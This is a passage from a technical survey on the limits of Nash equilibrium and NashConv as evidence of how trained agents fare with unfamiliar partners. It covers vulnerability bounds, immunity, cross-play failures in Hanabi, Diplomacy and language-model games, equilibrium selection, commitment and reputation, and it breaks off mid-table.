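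That isn't enough for a guarantee, because Offense-Defense is such a game. The missing condition is what MacQueen and Wright call subgame stability. A game has it with tolerance $\gamma$ if, at every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than $\gamma$ in any single contest by changing its policy there. For games that meet both conditions, they proved that

$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi) \leq m_i \gamma,$$

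where $m_i$ is the number of contests that player $i$ takes part in.

The proof applies the two-player argument to each contest separately. The two players in a contest have opposed interests, so a partner who can gain at most $\gamma$ can reduce the agent's payoff by at most $\gamma$. Each partner's effect on the agent depends only on that partner's own policy, so partners can do the most harm without coordinating, and the agent's losses add up across contests. In Offense-Defense, each attacker could gain $\beta$ in its contest with player 0, so $\gamma$ is $\beta$. Player 0 is in two contests, so the bound is $2\beta$, which equals its actual vulnerability.

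The theorem covers more than exact Nash equilibria. Many self-play methods minimise regret, meaning that over time no fixed choice would have done much better than what the learner actually did. In general, these learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which their choices may depend on each other. New partners didn't share the training history that produced this coordination, so the agent has to play its own part without it. In constant-sum polymatrix games, the players' separate strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, but in other games they may not. In a small game in MacQueen and Wright's appendix, two players earn 0.5 each on average when they coordinate, but -0.25 when they keep the same individual probabilities and randomise independently.

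Most games don't split exactly into contests. A second theorem covers any game in which one can turn the payoffs into those of a constant-sum polymatrix game by changing each by at most $\delta$. With $n$ players, the bound becomes

$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi) \leq (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta,$$

provided that the tolerance $\gamma$ also holds at profiles that are within $2n\delta$ of equilibrium in the altered game. Every game satisfies this for some $\gamma$ and $\delta$, but the resulting bound may be useless. For the Stag Hunt, one can make the payoffs add up to 5.5 in every cell by changing each by at most 1.25. In the altered game no player can ever gain more than 1.5 by switching. The bound is $1.5 + 2 \cdot 1.25 = 4$, which is everything a stag hunter has.

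The bound can be much tighter if the partners are known to avoid foolish moves. MacQueen and Wright describe a card game called Bad Card that has no polymatrix form, because a player's result depends on what two others do in combination. Once they removed the moves in which someone folds a good card, the game became exactly polymatrix. A third version of the theorem therefore requires the approximation to hold only for the policies that self-play produces, but its guarantee covers only partners who also learned by self-play.

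They tested this version on three-player Leduc poker, with eight cards and two betting rounds. They ran CFR+ 900 times from random starting points, sorted the results into 30 groups of 30, and fitted a polymatrix game to each group. On average $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. They then played the policies in each group against each other and recorded the worst loss. The bound was between 1.89 and 3.05 times that loss, so the policies lost very little against policies from other runs in their group.

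These results are encouraging for CFR+ in Leduc poker, but they provide little evidence about hostile partners, because CFR+ also produced every partner in the test. The partners were also fairly alike. MacQueen and Wright report that the two most dissimilar profiles in a group differed by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (completely different play). The most diverse group was also the most vulnerable. For contrast, they ran a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Success was worth 1, and an agent could lose almost all of it when its partners came from other training runs. In that game $\delta$ was 0.5, so the bound was about 1.

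The Leduc policies also had low deviation gains, at most 0.013 for any player, so they had both low NashConv and low vulnerability. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that something similar explains why agents trained by self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold'em, but that game is too large for them to check this.

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) gives more direct evidence that equilibrium play can succeed without a guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales entered an exact equilibrium policy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten agents from a class project, which used methods ranging from hand-written rules to neural networks. The equilibrium agent finished first with a score of 2.81, ahead of 2.54 for the runner-up. However, the game is very small, and none of the opponents had been built to gang up on the equilibrium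 agent. The game also has infinitely many equilibria, all with a NashConv of zero, so the researchers needed another criterion to choose among them. They used an equilibrium that earlier researchers had singled out for its worst-case payoff against the other known equilibria.

### Immunity and resilience

Designers of protocols for large networks can't assume that every machine works properly or that users act alone. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues therefore strengthened Nash equilibrium for settings where players share secrets or compute a result together from private information (*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, 2006). *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the full definitions.

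A profile is $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ players can change their policies together so that every member gains. The strong version rules out joint changes that benefit even one member. A profile is $t$-immune if no group of up to $t$ players can lower anyone else's payoff. A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium is $t$-immune and stays $k$-resilient however up to $t$ other players behave. Nash equilibrium is the case $(1,0)$, which covers only players who deviate alone and guarantees no immunity.

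Resilience accounts for joint deviations, which NashConv ignores, and immunity accounts for the losses that deviations cause other agents. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) shows with a bargaining example that a profile can be resilient without being immune. If all the agents stay at the table, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and if anyone leaves, those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so the profile where everyone stays is $k$-resilient for every $k$. It isn't even 1-immune, because one departure lowers everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. If each of 100 agents leaves by accident 1% of the time, an agent who stays finds all the others still there only 37% of the time. It earns 0.74 on average and would do better to leave. In Offense-Defense, the equilibrium where player 0 relaxes is neither 2-resilient nor 1-immune, because the two attackers gain by attacking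 together and even one attacker lowers player 0's payoff by $\beta$.

Immunity is an all-or-nothing condition, but *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) introduces a graded form. A profile is $(t,r)$-immune if the remaining players lose at most $r$ when $t$ players deviate. If $t$ is one less than the number of players, the smallest $r$ that works is the largest vulnerability of any player at the profile. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a tool for security problems, uses the strict form and calls the $t$ deviating players "Byzantine", a computer science term for participants who may do anything.

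An equilibrium that meets these stronger conditions may not exist. Halpern notes that existence is guaranteed in general only for the case $(1,0)$. Chicken, for example, has no 1-immune equilibrium. When one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the one going straight drops from 3 to 0 if the other stops swerving, and the randomised equilibrium is also vulnerable. A trusted mediator can sometimes help. Soldiers who must agree on whether to attack, despite traitors among them, can all get the general's order from the mediator. If there are more than $3k + 3t$ players, they can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, even without knowing each other's payoffs, so tolerating one selfish player and one traitor this way takes at least seven players.

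### Whether a rational partner would do it

A hunter who abandons the stag gives up 1, as does the partner who continues instead of stopping at 5. A reasonable objection is that rational partners would do neither, so an agent needn't prepare for these deviations. MacQueen and Wright accept the premise that partners have their own interests and are unlikely to choose a policy just to hurt the agent.

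To account for this objection, one can exclude from $S$ any switch that lowers the partner's own payoff. The stag hunter's vulnerability then falls from 4 to 0, and that of the agent in the stopping game from 105 to 0. Vulnerability doesn't fall in the other examples, because those switches don't hurt the player who makes them. The defector in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma gains 0.01 by switching, and the partners in Chicken and the Top/Bottom game break even. In Offense-Defense, each attacker also breaks even if it assumes that the other won't switch. If both switch on that assumption, player 0 loses $2\beta$ even though the attackers haven't coordinated.

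If the switch does lower the partner's payoff, the objection depends on the partner not making mistakes. Quantal response is a common model of human error in which people choose better actions more often, but not always. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) cites several experiments in which the model predicted people's choices well. In its usual form, the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes.

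Against a stag hunter, a partner with $\lambda = 1$ hunts hare 27% of the time. The stag hunter earns 2.92 on average, slightly less than the 3 it could have had for certain. In the stopping game, even a careful partner with $\lambda = 5$ continues about once in 150 games, which lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.7. How often such errors happen depends on how much payoff the partner loses by making them. NashConv doesn't measure that loss, because a deviation gain is zero whether the alternative is worse by 0.001 or by 1,000. For general-sum games, Milec and colleagues reported what a policy earns against error-prone partners and against best-responding ones, instead of its exploitability.

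The objection also assumes that the analyst knows what the partners want. Halpern gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network. Sharing brought users no benefit and exposed them to lawsuits, so by the obvious payoffs nobody should have shared. Nearly 70% of users shared nothing, but the top 1% of sharing machines supplied nearly half of all responses. Their owners may have enjoyed providing the music. Abraham and colleagues suggest thinking of apparently malicious players in the same way, as rational players whose payoffs nobody else knows. In the Stag Hunt, a partner who values a hare at 4.1 instead of 3 does better by leaving the stag equilibrium, and a NashConv of zero calculated from the wrong payoffs would not reflect that incentive.

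Spite is a special case of unexpected payoffs. Suppose the partner subtracts some fraction $w$ of the agent's payoff from its own. Hunting stag is then worth $4 - 4w$ to the partner and hunting hare is worth 3, so the partner switches to hare when $w$ exceeds 1/4. Faults, such as crashes, don't depend on payoffs.

Finally, the objection assumes that nobody else can influence the partner's choice. Abraham and colleagues mention that one player could control a whole group by making threats, offering side payments or hijacking several machines on a network. In the Stag Hunt, anyone who wants the agent to get nothing only has to offer its partner slightly more than 1.

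## Equilibrium strategies that fail when paired with each other

Two agents can do badly together even if each plays an equilibrium policy, because a general-sum game may have several equilibria and each agent may have learned a different one. MacQueen and Wright give the example of a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose one pair of agents trains together and settles on *a*, while a second pair settles on *b*. Both pairs get the maximum payoff and have a NashConv of 0. But if the row player from the first pair plays with the column player from the second, both get 0. Each could gain 1 by switching alone, so NashConv for this new pair is 2, the highest value possible in the game.

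Calculating NashConv for the two agents being paired reveals the problem, but the zeros from training were calculated for other pairs. In a two-player zero-sum game, those zeros would have been enough, because policies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired.

### Two drivers who both go straight

Suppose two pairs of drivers are trained to play Chicken. In one pair, the row player learns to go straight and the column player learns to swerve, while the other pair learns the opposite. Each pair is at an equilibrium. If the two drivers that learned to go straight meet, they crash and earn 0 each, although each earned 3 in training. The table shows what a driver earns with each policy that belongs to some equilibrium of the game.

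| Driver's policy | Partner swerves | Partner randomises evenly | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Randomise evenly | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Go straight | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

In all nine cells, both policies come from equilibria with a NashConv of 0, yet the payoffs span the game's full range, from 0 to 3. Knowing that an agent plays an equilibrium strategy therefore isn't enough to predict its payoff, unless one also knows which equilibrium its partner's policy comes from. A mismatch can even help, as when two drivers that both learned to swerve earn 2 each instead of 1, although NashConv is 2 there, as it is for the crash.

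The partner here doesn't switch policies, so the previous section's objection that a rational partner wouldn't switch to a policy that hurts both sides doesn't apply. It goes straight because that was its best response to everyone it had met. A driver that goes straight has a vulnerability of 3 whether the set $S$ in the definition of vulnerability contains every policy or only equilibrium policies.

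### Agents from separate training runs

Lanctot and colleagues measured this kind of loss in the 2017 partner-swapping experiment mentioned in the first section. The training runs differed only in their random seed, and each pairing played 100 episodes. The researchers called the effect joint-policy correlation and summarised it as the share of reward that agents lose when paired with partners from other runs.

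| Game | Reward, same run | Reward, different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The loss was larger on larger maps, where each agent saw less of the game. It almost vanished in the last two games, presumably because they required little coordination. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss on the largest laser tag map to 15.0% by training agents against mixtures of many policies instead of a single partner. Agents paired with partners from the same run then earned slightly less than before (18.72), but those paired with partners from different runs earned almost three times as much (15.90). However, nobody had shown that the original agents were at an equilibrium.

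Hanabi gives clearer evidence on that point. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on their partners' hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve two-player agents with each of several methods, one for each combination of four network designs and three random seeds. Every pairing of agents trained with the same method played 10,000 games. The maximum score is 25.

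| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (an algorithm called SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Both players receive the same score, which can't exceed 25, so in the first row neither player could have gained more than about 1 point by changing its policy, and NashConv was at most about 2. Yet the agents lost more than 21 points when they changed partners. In the last row, the same calculation gives almost the same upper bound on NashConv, but the agents lost only 2 points.

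The agents had invented incompatible codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so no colour can carry a private meaning. The extra task of predicting whether a card is playable also helped.

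Different network designs may explain some of the gap. A published self-play agent that Hu and colleagues used in another test still scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed. But twenty members of a board game club averaged only 9.15 points with that agent, compared with 15.75 with the best other-play agent.

Later methods narrowed the gap further, sometimes by lowering self-play scores. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 with agents from other runs, while agents trained with a new method that avoids conventions scored 20.52 and 20.41. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) used a standard algorithm and nearly closed the gap by giving agents a larger bonus for acting unpredictably during training. The smaller bonus produced the best self-play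 scores but very low scores with agents from other runs, so tuning the bonus on self-play alone would have selected agents that play poorly with new partners.

Separately trained agents can still learn compatible conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that driving agents from five training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

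### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. The payoffs sum to a constant, but with seven players this doesn't guarantee that strategies from different equilibria work together, and players need temporary allies to make progress. In the no-press version they can't talk. An order to support another player's unit works only if it matches that unit's move exactly, so two players attacking a third must have the same idea of who attacks and who supports. Several such arrangements may be stable.

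*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player tests, one agent played six copies of another, so equally good agents would average 14.3%. One opponent was SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games.

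| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

No single agent in the table scored above 14.3% when surrounded by copies of the other agent in its pairing, although an agent that was simply better would be expected to. Even two runs of the same algorithm seem to have settled on ways of playing that an outsider couldn't fit into. The starting point of training also mattered. An agent that used a similar learning method but started from human games scored 36.3% among six SearchBots and only 3.2% among six DORAs. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), kept most of the self-play procedure but started from a policy learned from human games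 and kept the agent close to it throughout training.

It is less certain that DORA had reached an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with its having done so. In the two-player version, an opponent they trained specifically against DORA beat it in 90.5% of games, so DORA was far from equilibrium there. Some of its trouble with unfamiliar partners in the full game may have come from ordinary weaknesses in its play.

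### Language models

Language models trained on much of the same text might share more conventions than agents that learned a game from scratch. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four open models from two families, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. All twelve ordered pairings of different models played several games for 50 rounds, with ten repetitions each. They measured how far the players' action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium.

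When asked only to name an action, the models mostly coordinated. In the Stag Hunt, the average distance was at most 0.07 in every pairing. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, which favoured the model in the first seat, even though the prompt told the model in the second seat that it would get a higher payoff from football.

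So these models shared a way of choosing between equilibria, but it may be fragile. The opera was also the first option listed, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for the first player from a preference for the first option. Coordination in self-play got worse when the models reasoned before answering, because the second player began to hold out for football. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had each model play itself in 48 random games with neutral action names, even the best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of them.

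The Prisoner's Dilemma results depended heavily on the partner. The three larger models cooperated with each other in every round and scored 3 per round, but with the smallest model they ended up in mutual defection, which scores 1. A large model's score with a copy of itself was therefore a poor guide to its score with the smallest model. This isn't a case of two equilibrium strategies failing when paired, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

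Playing against a copy doesn't guarantee coordination either. In Chicken, two identical drivers that choose the same action either both swerve or both crash. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in one-shot games without communication. In most types of two-player game, several models did better than a Nash benchmark. In games where players have to choose different actions, and in Battle of the Sexes, the open-weight models did worse.

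In Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) teamed one copy of Grok 3 Mini with copies of o4-mini. Playing with copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues had seen. However, both models scored far below the specialised agents even with copies of themselves. Scores that low leave a lot of room for a player to gain by deviating, so the results don't show how well two agents near different equilibria would play together.

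*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with richer situations, such as haggling and collective action by workers. Agents met unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the group's majority and sometimes as its minority. Some did moderately well in negotiations but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The contest scored agents on how much they cooperated, so clashing conventions are only one possible explanation for the failures.

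### Whether a selection rule solves the problem

If agents fail because they learned different equilibria, one remedy is to have every agent choose its equilibrium by the same rule. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a selection procedure that uses two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the risk-dominant equilibrium as the least risky one when players are unsure which equilibrium the others have in mind.

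In a two-by-two game with two pure-strategy equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, a player who leaves the stag equilibrium drops from 4 to 3, so the product is $1 \times 1 = 1$. A player who leaves the hare equilibrium drops from 3 to 0, so the product is $3 \times 3 = 9$. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, although stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4 instead of 3.

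If the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time.

Suppose one designer builds an agent that follows payoff dominance and another builds one that follows risk dominance. The first hunts stag and gets 0, the second hunts hare and gets 3, and NashConv is 4, even though each agent followed a reasonable rule and chose its policy from an equilibrium. The designers' choice between the two rules has the same payoff table as the Stag Hunt, with "payoff dominance" in place of "stag" and "risk dominance" in place of "hare". Agreeing on a rule is therefore another coordination problem, and the payoffs don't guarantee that both designers will choose the same rule.

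Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure avoids this problem by fixing the order in which its criteria apply. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version on a large collection of games and obtained a single equilibrium for each. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected payoff-dominant equilibria in 328 and risk-dominant ones in 1,026. But an agent gains from following this procedure only if its partner also follows it or happens to reach the same equilibrium another way.

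Agents might also arrive at a common equilibrium through learning. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites earlier work in which continued small random shocks eventually lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), the equilibrium that learners reach depends on their attitude to risk. In a game where one equilibrium has a payoff of 4 and a safer one has a payoff of 3, sufficiently risk-seeking populations end up at the first and sufficiently risk-averse populations at the second. So two developers who give their agents different attitudes to risk could produce agents that fail to coordinate with each other, even if each developer's agents coordinate perfectly among themselves.

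In the matching game at the start of this section, neither criterion distinguishes between *a* and *b*, because the two equilibria have the same payoffs and the same losses from deviating. Neither criterion determines who swerves in Chicken, either. A rule that treats both drivers alike leaves only the randomised equilibrium, where they crash a quarter of the time. To do better, the rule has to use a difference between the drivers that both of them know, such as which one is coming from the right.

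Hu and colleagues designed other-play as a shared rule for cases where several equilibria look alike. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if their choices match. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Every matching choice is an equilibrium, and payoff dominance offers no way to choose among the nine better levers, so strangers who pick one of them at random match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-play selects the tenth lever because it is the only one that both can identify without agreeing on a lever beforehand, and two agents that use other-play earn 0.9. But an other-play agent paired with an ordinary self-play agent earns nothing, since self-play that maximises the team's score never settles on the tenth lever. Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best learning rule for an agent whose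 partner also uses it, and they propose that independent designers could agree on it in advance.

Agreement is harder when the players want different equilibria. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied bargaining problems in which several outcomes count as cooperative but the players rank them differently. They found that learning methods meant to produce cooperation can fail in these games when the agents have learned different norms. They suggest policies that adapt to a partner's norm, but warn that adapting can make an agent exploitable. In Chicken, for example, a driver who accepts either equilibrium avoids the crash but swerves for anyone who insists on going straight.

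## Partners who commit first or know more

The rules of a game fix who moves when and what each player knows before moving, and NashConv measures only the gains from deviations those rules allow. In Chicken, neither driver sees the other's choice in advance, so a deviation is just a different probability of swerving. If the partner can lock its steering before the agent decides, or knows something the agent doesn't, the two are playing a different game, and a NashConv of zero in the original game may be weak evidence of how well the agent will do.

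Vulnerability has the same limitation. Even the set of all partner policies contains only those that the game's rules allow, so it leaves out partners who move earlier or see more than the rules allow.

### Committing first

Suppose the partner in Chicken visibly locks its steering wheel so that it can only go straight. The agent then earns 1 if it swerves and 0 if it doesn't, so it swerves, and the partner earns 3. NashConv is zero because this outcome is an equilibrium of the game. But it is the agent's worst equilibrium. The agent would have earned 1.5 at the randomised equilibrium and 3 at the one where the partner swerves.

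In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling made moves like this central to the study of bargaining. He argued that a party can strengthen its position by giving up its freedom to choose, as long as the other side knows. A driver who locks the wheel in secret gains nothing, because the other driver has no new reason to swerve.

The most a player can earn by committing first is its Stackelberg value, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied firms that set their output before their rivals do. The player who commits is the leader and the one who responds is the follower. If $BR_2(\pi_1)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to the leader's policy $\pi_1$, the Stackelberg value is

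$$\max_{\pi_1} \; \max_{\pi_2 \in BR_2(\pi_1)} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The second maximum is there because, by convention, a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader likes most. In two-player zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game because, by the minimax theorem, committing first gives no advantage.

In Chicken, the leader's best commitment is to go straight every time. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that when the best commitment involves no randomness, it forms a Nash equilibrium together with the follower's best response, except in games with certain kinds of ties. That is why NashConv is zero after the partner locks its wheel. In other games the leader does better by randomising, as in this one:

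| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player prefers Up whatever the column player does. The column player therefore chooses Left, so the row player earns 2 and the column player earns 1. This is the only equilibrium.

If the row player commits to choosing Up with probability $p$, the column player earns $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so it chooses Right when $p$ is below 1/2. The row player then earns $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which grows as $p$ approaches 1/2. At $p = 1/2$, the column player is indifferent and, by the convention, chooses Right, so the row player earns 3.5 and the column player earns 0.5. A row player who doesn't want to rely on the tie can choose Up 49% of the time and earn 3.49.

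Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used this game in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), which also gives a general method for two-player games. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. It then picks the best of these mixtures. Each search is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. In this game, Left is a best response if $p$ is at least 1/2, which gives the leader at most 2. Right is a best response if $p$ is at most 1/2, which gives the leader up to 3.5.

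The leader plays Down half the time, although Up would always give it a higher payoff. Without a binding commitment, the follower would have no reason to believe the leader would do this. If the leader could switch to Up after the follower chose Right, it would gain 0.5, so NashConv at this outcome is 0.5 in the simultaneous game. NashConv is calculated as if the leader were free to switch, so it is worse here than at the equilibrium, even though the leader can enforce this outcome and avoid the equilibrium by committing.

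In the same game, a leader who can't randomise still gains by committing. If it commits to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader earns 3 instead of 2. The follower still earns 1, so only the randomised commitment lowers the follower's payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through this game and wrongly concludes that a leader who can't randomise captures none of the gain.

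Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who may randomise does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The basic reason is that the leader can always commit to its equilibrium policy, to which the follower's equilibrium policy is a best response. They extended the result to correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a shared signal.

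The follower has weaker protection. A best response earns at least the security value, so the leader can only take away what the follower would have earned above it. In both games so far, the leader leaves the follower with exactly that value, which is 1 in Chicken and 0.5 in the Up/Down game.

Commitment can also help both players. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter visibly commits to the stag, the other's best response is to hunt it too, and both earn 4.

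### Take it or leave it

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of 10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers $s$ and the responder accepts any offer of at least $s$. The proposer would get nothing by offering less and would keep less by offering more. The responder gets $s$ and could not get more with any other rule for accepting offers. NashConv is therefore zero for every $s$ from 0 to 10, which covers every possible division of the money.

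Game theorists usually narrow this down with subgame perfection, which requires a policy to be optimal in every situation the rules allow, including those that never arise. A responder who insists on 5 violates this requirement, because they would refuse an offer of 2 and lose 2. If the players can divide the money as finely as they like, only one profile satisfies it. The proposer offers nothing, and the responder accepts every offer, even nothing.

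In the stopping game described earlier, a similar refinement removed a blunder that would have lost the agent 104. In the ultimatum game, it removes the responder's refusal of low offers, which is all that keeps the proposer from making them. Both the blunder and the refusal give up money in a situation that doesn't arise at equilibrium. So a stricter test than NashConv can select an agent that is worse off.

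The proposer gets everything because it commits to an offer, while the responder can't commit to a minimum it will accept. If the responder could visibly commit first to refusing anything below 9.99, the proposer's best response would be to offer 9.99.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten language models bargain over the price of a single good, each against a copy of itself. In the shortest version, one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse, as in the ultimatum game. The table shows GPT-5.1's average share of the gains from trade as the seller in games that ended in a deal.

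| What the two sides knew | Seller moved first | Seller moved second |
|---|---|---|
| That a profitable price existed | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| The seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value | 97.3% | 0.4% |

The same model played both sides, so the difference within each row comes from the order of moves, not from bargaining skill. Each figure comes from only 15 pairs of costs and values, but a gap of 97 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With exact information, GPT-5.1 came very close to the subgame-perfect division.

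Other models moved away from the subgame-perfect outcome when they could exchange more messages. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, if one side got everything, to 1 for an equal split. With exact information, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Subgame perfection predicts no such change, because the side that starts also makes the last offer in the longer version and can wait for that offer.

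Some models did something like that. With six messages and exact information, GPT-5.1 made an offer at the last opportunity in 56.7% of negotiations, and in 76.5% of those cases it demanded a larger share than in its previous proposal. Even with six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they started the negotiation and 17.4% when they didn't.

### Reputation

A partner that can't bind itself to an action can get the same advantage from a reputation. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all the earlier play. The opponents think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that the long-lived player always uses the action it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that in every Nash equilibrium, a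 patient enough player earns at least nearly as much as if it had really committed.

In Chicken, for example, suppose opponents initially give a 1% chance that a driver always goes straight and a 99% chance that it chooses freely. An opponent swerves if it thinks the driver will go straight with probability above 1/2, so one that doesn't swerve must have put that probability at 1/2 or less. If the driver then goes straight, by Bayes' rule, the next opponent must at least double the probability that this driver always goes straight. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%, and from then on every opponent swerves.

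The driver therefore has to endure at most six crashes. Over 1,000 rounds, it can average at least 2.98 by always going straight, compared with 3 for a driver with a locked wheel. Nearly all of the opponents earn only 1, even though they make no mistakes and NashConv for the whole series of encounters is zero.

A player can build a reputation only for behaviour that opponents can observe. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modification when players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell different policies apart. For instance, a shop can't build a reputation for good service if distrustful customers never come in.

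An agent that learns by trial and error can become a follower without reasoning about its partner. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that any reasonable learning algorithm that repeatedly plays against a leader with a fixed policy will learn to best-respond, so the leader gets its Stackelberg payoff.

### Followers that don't respond

Committing first helps the leader only if the follower's policy responds to the commitment. The table gives the payoffs in the Up/Down game, with the leader's first, for a follower that best-responds and for one that always chooses Left.

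| Leader's policy | Follower best-responds | Follower always chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Half Up, half Down | 3.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Always Down | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower always chooses Left, the leader's best choice is Up, and the follower keeps its equilibrium payoff of 1. If the leader instead commits to an even mixture, the follower earns 0.5 from either Left or Right. It therefore loses nothing by choosing Left, but the leader gets 1.5 instead of the 3.5 it would get if the follower chose Right.

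In the simultaneous game, both followers choose Left against a row player that chooses Up, and NashConv is zero with either of them. NashConv therefore does not show that a leader can halve one follower's payoff but cannot reduce the other's.

Always choosing Left is a commitment, and it protects the follower only if the leader finds out in time. If the leader has already committed to Down, this follower gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get from Right. The result is worse for both players in Chicken, where two drivers who lock their wheels at the same moment crash. Garrido-Merchán gives frozen network weights as an example of commitment in machine learning, but notes that an agent is a leader only if the follower can observe its policy. Two developers who each freeze an agent that never yields, without telling the other, are in the same position as the two drivers.

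### What the other side knows

A partner with more information can cause a different kind of harm. Suppose a seller has an item whose value to the seller is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The item is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, who makes a single offer that the seller accepts or refuses.

If neither side knows the quality, the item is worth 50 on average to the seller and 75 to the buyer. The seller accepts any offer of at least 50, the buyer offers 50, and the buyer gains 25 on average. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so NashConv is zero. Even a seller trying to hurt the buyer can't cause an average loss, because it can't pick out the bad items to sell, and the worst it can do is refuse the offer.

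Now suppose the seller knows the quality and the buyer makes the same offer.

| | Seller doesn't know the quality | Seller knows the quality |
|---|---|---|
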